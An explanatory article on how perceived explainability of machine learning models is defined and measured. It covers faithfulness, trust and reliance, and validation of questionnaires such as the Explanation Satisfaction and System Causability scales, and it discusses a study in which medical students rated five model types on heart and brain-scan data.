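# Perceived explainability of machine learning models: how it is measured and how it affects end users' trust and reliance

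## What perceived explainability means

Perceived explainability is how understandable a machine learning model, or an explanation of its output, seems to the person who has to use it. Researchers usually measure it by showing people a model's prediction with an explanation and asking them to rate the explanation on a scale. The topic belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. The term is about half a century old and first described work on expert systems. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, attribute the field's second wave to the popularity of machine learning, whose models can be very hard to understand. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has added pressure by requiring that people affected by automated decisions receive "meaningful information about the logic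 involved".

Much of this work starts from what Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a running hypothesis: more transparent systems will help users understand them, and users who understand them will trust them. Experiments can test each of these claims about people if researchers distinguish between terms that many use interchangeably.

### A model, a doctor and a black box

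A doctor expects to send a patient home, but a model flags the patient for heart disease. The doctor must decide whether to order further tests or overrule the model. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) uses a public dataset that could train such a model. For each of 303 patients, the dataset has 13 features (a feature is one input, such as age or cholesterol) and a label for whether the patient had heart disease. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that connect the features with the label. The result is a trained model, a function that takes a new patient's 13 values and returns a prediction.

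The doctor is an end user, someone who uses a model's outputs in work or daily life but did not build it. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, list doctors, loan officers, judges and hiring managers as typical users, and distinguish them from developers, regulators, the organisations that deploy a system, and affected parties such as the patient. A developer may want to find a bug, whereas the doctor wants to know what to do about this patient.

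How much of the model the doctor could follow depends on its form. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions about the features. The trees that Herm and colleagues trained were five or six levels deep, so a prediction takes about that many questions. Their neural network for the same patients had eight hidden layers, each doing further arithmetic on the results of the previous one. Such a network is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses this term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that their owners keep secret, which may be quite simple.

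A drawing of a small decision tree shows the whole model, so it serves as the explanation. A black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local explanation gives the reasons for a single output. Liao and Varshney point out that a shallow tree provides both, since the whole drawing is the global view and one patient's path through it is the local view.

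### Types of explanation and the questions they answer

User studies often label explanations by the question a user might ask. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) describes six such types, and later experiments have used its labels. The heart examples below are invented.

| Label | Kind of explanation | Example for the heart patient |
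|---|---|---|
| How | A view of the model's overall logic | Chest pain on exertion, age and maximum heart rate settle most predictions. |
| Why | Feature attribution | Chest pain on exertion raised this patient's risk score most. |
| Why not | Feature attribution set against the output the user expected | A "healthy" prediction would have needed no chest pain on exertion; this patient has it. |
| How to | Counterfactual | With a maximum heart rate 20 beats higher, the model would not have flagged the patient. |
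| What if | The user changes an input and watches the output | A lower cholesterol value moves the score from 0.80 to 0.74. |
| What else | Example-based | Three earlier patients had similar records, and all three had heart disease. |

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. Two methods for computing it recur in the experiments. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model become the scores. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It considers the features entering the prediction in every possible order and gives each feature its average effect on the score. The attributions then add up to the gap between this patient's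 score and a baseline:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₃

Here f(x) is the patient's score, φ₀ is the average score over all patients, and φ₁ to φ₁₃ are the attributions of the 13 features. If the average is 0.45 and this patient scores 0.80, the attributions must sum to 0.35. For example, they might be +0.25 for chest pain, +0.15 for age and −0.05 for a normal electrocardiogram, with the rest near zero.

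Studies can use the same label for different kinds of explanation. For Mohseni and colleagues, a why-not explanation is contrastive, meaning that it accounts for the difference between the prediction and what the user expected. Herm and colleagues tested explanation types with brain scans, and their why-not picture highlighted the areas that were *not* relevant to the prediction. They also merged "what if" into "how to". A result about "why-not explanations" in one study may therefore not apply to explanations with the same name in another.

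### Four things that "explainable" can refer to

Interpretability is a property of the model. It is the extent to which a person could in principle follow how the model turns inputs into outputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that even this covers more than one idea, and divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has its own intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will converge to a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined, sorts models by Lipton's dimensions, and limits the depth of its decision trees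 to keep them simulatable.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. An explanation can match the model's predictions without being faithful, as Rudin illustrates with an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race, which correlates with both in the data. A separate explanation model could therefore imitate the predictions well with a rule about race, but that rule would give a defendant a false account of how the score was produced.

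One way to measure faithfulness is to disturb the inputs. Take a set S of features, replace their values, and record how far the score drops. If the attributions are faithful, their sum over S should track that drop:

f(x) − f(x with S replaced) ≈ sum of φᵢ for the features i in S

Repeating this for many sets gives a correlation. This correlation is one of eight criteria that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares, and they do not all rank explanations the same way. The paper attributes the disagreement to faithfulness being incompletely specified, so that anyone who measures it has to make choices that the word leaves open. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to say which test was used.

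The other two senses concern the user. Perceived explainability is how well users say they understand the model. Demonstrated understanding is measured by a test, most often forward simulation, in which the user predicts the model's output for new cases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and distinguished the two as subjective and objective understanding. The distinction is useful because explanations affect the two differently.

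In the heart clinic, each of the four can be high while another is low. Suppose the network relies on maximum heart rate, which falls with age. A simpler model that uses age could reproduce nearly all of the network's outputs, and the screen would then read "flagged because of the patient's age". The doctor might find that explanation clear and rate it highly. But it would be unfaithful, and it would lead the doctor to expect a flag for a fit seventy-year-old whose maximum heart rate is still high, when the network would not flag that patient.

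A faithful explanation can also confuse people. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A faithful explanation would have to show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Many doctors would find that baffling, but they need to know it before they use the model to decide who gets treatment first.

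Interpretability guarantees neither perceived nor demonstrated understanding. A linear formula with 13 weights can be inspected, but a doctor who has never worked with standardised inputs may rate it as hard to understand and be unable to predict any of its outputs. Conversely, a doctor who has watched the neural network for a year may guess its output correctly for most patients through familiarity alone. This doctor has demonstrated understanding of a model with almost no interpretability, yet might report having no idea how it works.

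### Where explainability lies

Researchers disagree about whether explainability is a property of the model or depends on the person looking at it. Rudin argues most strongly that it should be inherent in the model. She argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful to a black box, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would be equal to it and make it unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

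For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models with a constrained form, often sparse ones that use few features. She denies that this constraint usually reduces accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful features, as the heart data are. She reports that in a project to predict electrical grid failures across New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data.

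Lipton argues that a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Weights that are easy to read can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The common diagrams that rank whole families of algorithms from opaque to interpretable are therefore poorly supported even without data from users, and users' ratings do not match them either.

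Rudin takes people into account: she justifies sparsity by the number of items a person can hold in mind, roughly seven, and her account of an interpretable model includes being "useful to someone". Lipton likewise notes that "reasonable time" is a subjective standard. Both are claims about human readers, so experiments with people can check them.

Miller starts from those readers. He defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and uses "explainability" to mean the same thing. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, he finds that people ask for explanations mostly when something surprises them, and that they want to know why it happened instead of what they expected. They want one or two causes rather than all of them, and they take an explanation as part of a conversation, shaped by what the explainer thinks they already know. Miller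 considers a list of everything that influenced the output to be causal attribution, not an explanation. The doctor who expected a healthy patient wants to know why the model's output was different, and a list of 13 scores may never answer that question.

Research in information systems, the discipline that studies how organisations use computing, also treats explainability as something people perceive. Herm and colleagues define it as the quality that an individual or a group of users perceives in an explanation, and apply the term interpretability only to the model. Liao and Varshney likewise hold that explainability depends on the perception of the person who receives the explanation. They argue that an approximate explanation, which leaves things out, can work as a translation for someone without technical knowledge, and that how much it needs to include depends on what the person wants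 to do with it.

Judging explainability from the audience's view is risky because an audience can be satisfied with a false explanation. Miller acknowledges that a system built to win trust might do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation. Lipton warns that a method tuned to placate users may produce misleading but plausible explanations, even unintentionally. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that an explanation can be faithful to the model's internals but leave people with a false sense of understanding. A high rating is evidence of how readers see an explanation, but it cannot show that the explanation is accurate, just as the number of branches in a decision tree cannot show that a doctor understood it.

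Inconsistent terminology makes the dispute harder to follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that its own authors struggle to keep track. It is safer to judge a study by what the researchers measured than by what they called it.

### Three levels of evaluation

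Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classified ways of measuring interpretability by how closely they match real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the model's help. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers check whether the model's explanations improve the doctors' work, such as by helping them catch more errors. The baseline is an explanation from a human colleague. This method gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive.

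Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, often using laypeople instead of specialists. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output, and the right answer is whatever the model would output, even if it is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Choosing between explanations measures participants' impressions, while the simulation tasks test their understanding, so a study that reports evaluating explanations with people may have measured either.

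In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. Researchers have often used proxies without that validation. According to a figure cited by Rong and colleagues, only about 20% of XAI evaluations involve human subjects.

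### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude that the model will perform well when something is at stake. The requirement that something be at stake comes from older research on automation and on organisations. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, trace it to a definition by Mayer and colleagues, who hold that trust is not involved when a person risks nothing. A doctor who assesses invented patients in an online survey risks very little, so the survey may measure something weaker than trust during clinical work. Visser and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and people do trust models that are not trustworthy.

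Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's output in an actual decision. It is appropriate when the doctor follows the model where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something users decide case by case.

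Researchers have used the word "trust" for both an attitude, which has to be measured with a questionnaire, and a behaviour, which has to be observed. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that each set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a model's judgement on whether hotel reviews were genuine, and reported that explanations increased trust. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people about an algorithm for university admissions, and found no effect of the explanation on trust. These results need not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

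Where the decision is a number, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates a patient's risk at 20%, then changes the estimate to 50% after seeing the model's estimate of 80%, the score is (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.5. This measures how far the doctor moved toward the model's estimate. To judge whether the move was appropriate, the researcher also needs to know the patient's actual condition.

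Scharowski and colleagues expect trust to make reliance more likely but not to determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect what people do. They cite an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's answers rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

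## Questionnaires that measure perceived explainability

Researchers measure perceived explainability by asking users about it. They usually ask how much users agree with short statements, called items, such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work". Users answer on a Likert scale, which runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The answer to any single item also depends on things the researcher did not mean to ask about, such as how a user interprets a particular word, so most questionnaires combine several items into one score.

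The table lists the main instruments. The last two measure trust, which researchers often study together with perceived explainability.

| Instrument | Format | Content or sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 items (7 since 2023), five-point agreement | The explanation "has sufficient detail" |
| Explanation goodness checklist | 7 yes/no questions for researchers | The explanation "helps me understand" how the tool works |
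| System Causability Scale | 10 items, five-point agreement | "I could change the level of detail on demand" |
| Subjective information processing awareness (SIPA) scale | 6 items | Two items each on transparency, understandability and predictability |
| Perceived System Predictability scale | 6 items, seven-point agreement | "The system behaves in a predictable manner" |
| Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) | 12 items | "I am wary of the system" |
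| Short form of the TIAS (S-TIAS) | 3 items | A selection for repeated use |

### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if its scores are consistent, and valid if they reflect what the researcher set out to measure. The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the answers to different items correlate. In its standardised form, which treats all items as equally variable, it is

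α = k r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Six items with an average correlation of 0.5 give 6(0.5) ÷ (1 + 5(0.5)) = 3 ÷ 3.5 = 0.86. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the minimum.

It is easy to raise alpha without improving the questionnaire, for example by adding items. Twelve items with the same average correlation of 0.5 would give 0.92. Rewording one item several times raises alpha even faster. Suppose the developer of a heart disease model writes six items such as "The explanation is clear", "The explanation is easy to read" and "The explanation is not confusing". Doctors will agree with all six if they like the tidy bar chart on the screen and disagree with all six if they find it cluttered. If the average correlation reaches 0.9, alpha is 0.98. But none of the items concerns whether the doctor can see why the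 model flagged the patient. A high alpha means that the items have something in common, but it doesn't identify what that is.

Researchers sometimes treat consistent answers across a questionnaire's items as evidence that it measures the intended concept. *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability* (Weber, Hußmann and Eiband, 2021) presents a questionnaire on how much people want software to explain itself. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. It put seven of their 15 questions in one group and "I am willing to trust the output of the system" in another. The grouping held up in a larger sample and the seven items had an alpha of 0.88, from which the researchers concluded that the scale consistently measured what it was meant to. Both results support grouping the seven items, but the researchers themselves decided that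 the group represented demand for explanations. Demand also differs from perceived explainability, since a user may want a better explanation because the current one is poor. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach) covers both users' perceptions of a technology's transparency and their need for it.

Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere. Experts can judge whether the items cover the concept. Researchers can check whether scores differ between groups that should differ, and whether they correlate more with measures of the same thing than with measures of other things. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews an example of this last check, in which a 51-item AI knowledge test correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test but only at 0.04 with a questionnaire on which the same people rated their own AI literacy.

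A questionnaire on perceived explainability can be valid without predicting test scores, because its purpose is to record an impression. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) treats satisfaction, comprehension and the performance of the human-AI team as separate levels of evaluation.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system being explained to them. This definition is close to perceived explainability, but their eight-item scale covers more. One item is about understanding how the tool works. The others are about whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for the user's goals, and whether it shows how to use the tool, how accurate it is and when to trust it. Researchers usually average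 the answers, so a doctor who strongly disagrees with the item on understanding but mildly agrees with the other seven would score 3.6 out of 5, above neutral.

The explanation goodness checklist has similar content, but its respondents are researchers who did not build the system. They answer yes or no to each question, judging the explanation without considering a user or task. The checklist therefore measures expert opinion rather than end users' perceptions.

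The satisfaction scale is widely used, but the evidence for it is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. They converted the answers into an index from −1 to 1 and cite a recommended minimum of 0.50. The averages for different groups of respondents ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. They then had eight students and junior researchers at their own institute rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored higher on average (42.75 against 30.00), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

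Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Eight five-point items add up to at most 40, so the volunteers who averaged 42.75 must have used a longer version or different response options. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. By the formula above, eight items with that correlation would have an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies a correlation of about 0.43. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, and later work has repeated this conclusion without the sample sizes. For example, *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) describes Hoffman and colleagues' scale as tested for content, construct and discriminant validity.

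The version of the scale in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has seven items because it omits the earlier item on when to trust the tool. The article also cautions that people may say an explanation satisfies them even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

### The System Causability Scale

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) designed a scale for doctors and other experts to rate an explanation quickly. They use "explainability" for the technical task of highlighting the parts of a model that contributed to its output, and "causability" for how well an explanation gives a particular user a causal understanding. Their scale measures causability, which is closer to what other researchers call perceived explainability. They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986 that designers use to test many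 kinds of products.

The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. Since the lowest rating is 1, scores run from 0.2 to 1, and a user who is neutral on everything gets 0.6. To illustrate the scale, one doctor rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, cholesterol and blood pressure. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The doctor gave full marks for understanding the explanations, but lower ratings on other items, such as whether the data included all relevant causal factors.

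This mixture makes the total hard to interpret. Some items are about understanding, while others are about the data, the speed of the interface or whether the user could adjust the level of detail. Two tools with equally clear explanations could receive different scores because one was slow. *Measures for explainable AI* likewise treats the scale as covering two separable things, the quality of the explanation and the user's satisfaction with it. The wording can also inflate the scores of people who tend to agree with everything, because agreement raises the score on all ten causability items. The older usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so these people end up near the middle.

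Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge a limit that applies to most of these questionnaires. Likert answers have an order, but the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and adding up the ratings assumes that all steps are equal.

According to Wijekoon and colleagues, the causability scale had been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine. They developed their own questionnaire for systems that give several explanations during a conversation. They collected 33 items from the causability scale and three of Hoffman's instruments, including a trust scale, and wrote seven more. After they removed identical items and merged those with very similar meanings, 32 of the 40 items remained.

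### How to build a scale: perceived predictability

All of the items discussed so far assume that the user has seen an explanation, so the obvious comparison group in an experiment, people who see no explanation, can't answer them. Both groups can answer questionnaires about the system itself. One is the SIPA scale, which Schrills, Sieger and colleagues tested as an efficient measure in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*. It covers how far users feel that a system lets them perceive, understand and predict how it processes information. These three parts come from the theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of what is happening around them and what will happen next.

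Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, consider the SIPA scale rigorous but argue that its two items on predictability are too few to show whether predictability has several aspects. They developed a longer scale for perceived predictability, the extent to which users feel they can predict what a system will do. This concept is narrower than perceived explainability, but the way they built the scale is a good example of validation.

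Researchers first asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most brought up prediction unprompted. Another 20 described what it was like to feel able to predict an AI system. From their answers, the researchers distinguished three aspects of this feeling. Epistemic predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system's behaviour. Aleatory predictability is the feeling that the behaviour is consistent. A die lacks this consistency, so even someone who knows exactly how it works cannot predict a throw. Effective predictability is the overall feeling of being able to tell what the system will do next.

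They wrote 60 candidate items based on the interviews and this theory. Six researchers in AI and related fields rated each item for relevance and clarity, and the team then removed 21 items and added one. Next, 20 online workers put the resulting 40 items into their own words and explained how they had chosen their answers. Some described a neutral opinion but had marked 5 out of 7, so the team labeled each of the seven points with words that earlier research had found to be roughly evenly spaced. After these interviews and a second round with five people, 12 items remained.

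The validation study used a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Each of 200 participants saw one of five versions, which differed in the number of examples and in how consistently the system classified them. Participants predicted the output for three shapes and then rated the 12 items. The researchers removed items that correlated above 0.85 with another item or closely resembled another item, leaving six items, two for each aspect. The score is the average of the six ratings.

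The six items had an average correlation of 0.804, so the formula gives 6(0.804) ÷ (1 + 5(0.804)) = 0.96, which matches the alpha that Schuff and colleagues report. The correlation is probably high partly because some items are worded similarly. The final scale includes both "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and an item stating that, based on past responses, "I know the responses the system will likely give me". Ratings also varied widely because participants had seen anything from a very orderly system to an erratic one, and this variation strengthens the correlations between items. In a second study, which used a sentiment classifier, alpha was 0.87.

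Factor analysis did not clearly separate the three aspects. One-factor and three-factor models both fitted the answers well, and scores for the three aspects correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. Schuff and colleagues recommend using the overall average in most cases and treating the aspects separately only when they are likely to differ, such as when a user has long experience with an erratic system.

The strongest evidence of validity comes from comparing the five versions. The most consistent system scored two points higher on the seven-point scale than the least consistent one. But doubling the number of examples for a partly inconsistent system raised the score by only half a point, which was not statistically significant. The scale therefore clearly detected inconsistent behaviour, but the evidence that it detects a lack of experience is weaker.

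It is less clear that the new scale measures something different from the SIPA scale. In the second study the two correlated at 0.86, which Schuff and colleagues interpret as overlap between distinct concepts. But measurement error limits how strongly any two questionnaires can correlate. These two had alphas of 0.87 and 0.85, so even if they measured exactly the same thing, we would expect them to correlate at only about √(0.87 × 0.85) = 0.86. The correlation therefore gives no reason to think users were reporting two different impressions.

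### Trust questionnaires

Trust questionnaires differ in whether they treat understanding as part of trust. The Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, does not include it. Its items describe the system as dependable or deceptive and the user as confident or wary. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) validated the scale for a range of AI applications and introduced the S-TIAS, a three-item version for studies that need to measure trust often without interrupting the user. Verí notes that scores on both versions predict people's intention to rely on a system but do not measure how competently they use it.

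Other questionnaires measure understanding as part of trust. In Madsen and Gregor's scale, perceived understandability is one of five components, with items such as "It is easy to follow what the system does". Hoffman and colleagues assembled a trust scale for explainable AI mostly from older questionnaires, and one of its items is that the tool's outputs "are very predictable". An experimenter who used this trust scale together with the predictability scale would give participants almost the same statement twice. Wijekoon and colleagues point out that nobody had tested the reliability of this set of items. Hoffman and colleagues had inferred it from the items' resemblance to those of reliable scales, but reliability depends on the particular set of items and on who answers them.

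In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested an existing questionnaire designed to give a single trust score, and found that two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one. If these are separate attitudes, a user can hold both at once, and averaging them into one score would make that user look indifferent.

### When trust items mention explanations

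The overlap is more serious when researchers rewrite trust items to fit their own study. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a program that lets people train models without programming. The 20 participants, half of them novices, filled in the eight-item satisfaction scale and ten trust items adapted from Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, which is different from the scale of the same name by Jian and colleagues. Three of the ten items mention explanations, including "I feel confident in relying on the model's outputs after receiving explanations". Another is that explanations make it easier to decide when to trust the system, which is nearly the same as the last item on the satisfaction scale, that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the model.

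Abarca and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two questionnaires, but if they had, part of it would have come from the wording. For a rough estimate, suppose that the three items follow satisfaction perfectly and the other seven have nothing to do with it. If both groups of items vary equally, the correlation between the trust score and satisfaction would be

0.3 ÷ √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.39

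A researcher could easily report this as evidence that people who are satisfied with explanations trust the model more, even though trust and satisfaction were unrelated in this example. The simplest precaution is to recalculate the correlation without the items that mention the other concept.

Researchers can also rely on such items instead of comparing participants who received explanations with those who did not. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved confidence and perceived predictability, but all of their participants received explanations, either one at a time or together. The trust items had an alpha of only 0.60, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting them.

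### Single ratings and home-made items

Schuff and colleagues write that studies of explanations typically use ad hoc, unvalidated ratings. Even studies that start from published questionnaires often change them. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), for instance, gave 196 German speakers the satisfaction scale, parts of a trust scale, and its own single ratings of accuracy, reliability, competence, understandability and trustworthiness. Evidence that a complete questionnaire is valid does not automatically apply to a selection of its items or to a translation. The study's comparison group, which saw only accuracy percentages, also had to rate those percentages as an "explanation of how the machine learner works".

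With one item per concept, it is hard to know whether participants tell the concepts apart. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of explanations in 30 scenarios. Participants gave one rating from 1 to 6 for each of seven qualities, including understandability, fairness, trust and overall satisfaction. Most of the ratings rose and fell together. Explanations that are good in one respect may tend to be good in others, or participants may have based all seven ratings on one general impression. Using two items for each quality would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the two understandability items correlated more strongly with each other than with the fairness items, participants would be distinguishing understandability from fairness.

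Short ratings still have advantages. A six-item scale for each of the seven qualities would have required 42 answers per scenario instead of seven, and tired participants answer carelessly. A single question can also fit its task better than a general questionnaire. In the same study, participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, which an ordinary agreement scale cannot express. Schuff and colleagues accept that a slider with the question "how well could you predict this function?" suited an earlier experiment on mathematical functions, and stress that an unvalidated item may still be valid.

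The random error in a single rating also matters less when researchers compare the averages of large groups. Averaging does not help if the item measures the wrong thing, such as how attractive the chart looks, because that error pushes everyone's ratings in the same direction. Researchers who need a short measure can shorten a validated scale, as was done to create the S-TIAS, or give a pilot group both the single item and a full questionnaire and check how closely the answers agree.

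## How end users rate models and explanations

Articles about explainable AI often include a diagram that ranks types of model by accuracy and explainability. Herm and colleagues combined several published diagrams into one. In their version, deep neural networks are the most accurate and the hardest to explain. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, come next, followed by support vector machines, decision trees and finally linear regression, which is the least accurate and the easiest to explain. Most authors draw this trade-off as a straight line or a smooth curve, so that every gain in accuracy lowers explainability.

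Herm and colleagues trace the curve to a theoretical distinction in statistics between a method's flexibility and its interpretability. Later authors replaced flexibility with accuracy, and some replaced interpretability with explainability. Both substitutions change the claim, because a flexible method can fit complicated patterns but is no more accurate for it when the patterns in the data are simple, and a model that is interpretable in principle may still be hard for a particular user to understand. The published versions of the curve mostly agreed on the order of the models, but Herm and colleagues found that nobody had tested this order with end users, so they ran two experiments.

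### Ratings of five types of model

For the first experiment, the researchers trained five models on the table of 303 heart patients and another five on 3,762 brain scans, of which 1,683 showed a tumour. The five types were linear regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a single decision tree, a random forest and a deep neural network. Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight, or coefficient, and adds up the results. An SVM looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. The random forest was an ensemble of 100 decision trees. To measure accuracy, they split the data into 15 parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other 14.

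The researchers recruited medical students online as raters. They avoided experienced doctors, because such doctors can have strong opinions about medical AI. After removing careless responses, they had 100 students for the heart data and 101 for the brain scans. Just over 40% of each group had no experience with AI. The students imagined being a physician who could not pass the case to anyone else. For each model, they looked at a picture of how it had reached specific predictions and rated the explanation's overall quality from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The researchers randomised the order of the models, left colours out of the pictures, and did not tell the students how accurate any model was.

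| Type of model | Heart data: accuracy | Heart data: median rating | Brain scans: accuracy | Brain scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| SVM | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

Herm and colleagues concluded that users see three groups of models rather than a gradual decline in explainability. Decision trees and random forests had high explainability, linear regression and SVMs were mediocre, and neural networks had none. Ratings differed significantly between groups but not within the first two. These labels are relative, since even the "high" group had a median of 4, the midpoint of the scale, for brain scans.

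The lower ratings for trees on brain scans make sense. A medical student knows what a question about chest pain means, but a scan has about 50,000 pixels, and the brightness of any one of them means very little. The researchers had therefore expected the choice of model not to affect ratings of brain scans. It did, although ratings of the four simpler models differed by only a point.

On the heart data, linear regression is the main exception to the curve. It should have had the highest rating, but the students put it in the middle. The other four models mostly follow the curve. From the decision tree through the random forest and the SVM to the neural network, accuracy rises from 74% to 84% while the median rating falls from 6 to 2, although the random forest and the SVM are in the opposite order from the diagram. The brain scan results fit the curve less well. The random forest and the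 SVM were equally accurate but belonged to different groups, and the two least accurate models were not the two with the highest ratings.

On the heart data, only linear regression differed significantly in accuracy from the other models. This fits Rudin's claim that simple models often do well on tables of meaningful features, but it does not show that the other four models were equally accurate. The neural network was more accurate than the decision tree by more than ten percentage points, or about 32 of the 303 patients.

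Some of the models were hardly usable on the brain scans. A program that always answered "no tumour" would be right for 2,079 of the 3,762 scans, or 55%. The decision tree was barely better, at 58%, and linear regression was worse, at 44%. Herm and colleagues wrote that they had made sure every model gave acceptable answers, so that users could in principle swap one for another. A linear model that does worse than a constant answer does not meet that standard, and readers can learn little about linear models in general from its position on a plot of accuracy against explainability.

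The students did not know how accurate the models were. They gave the linear model for brain scans a median rating of 3 and the neural network a median of 2, although the neural network was right twice as often. That is reasonable if the question is how clearly a model's reasons are presented. But the ratings cannot show how much accuracy users would give up for a clearer explanation, because nobody offered the students that choice.

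### What the students saw

Each model was shown with the display its structure provides, so the students may have been rating the display instead of the model. This is clearest for the neural network, which had no display. Its median rating of 2 reflects the lack of an explanation, and any model shown without a display, even a decision tree, would probably have received the same rating.

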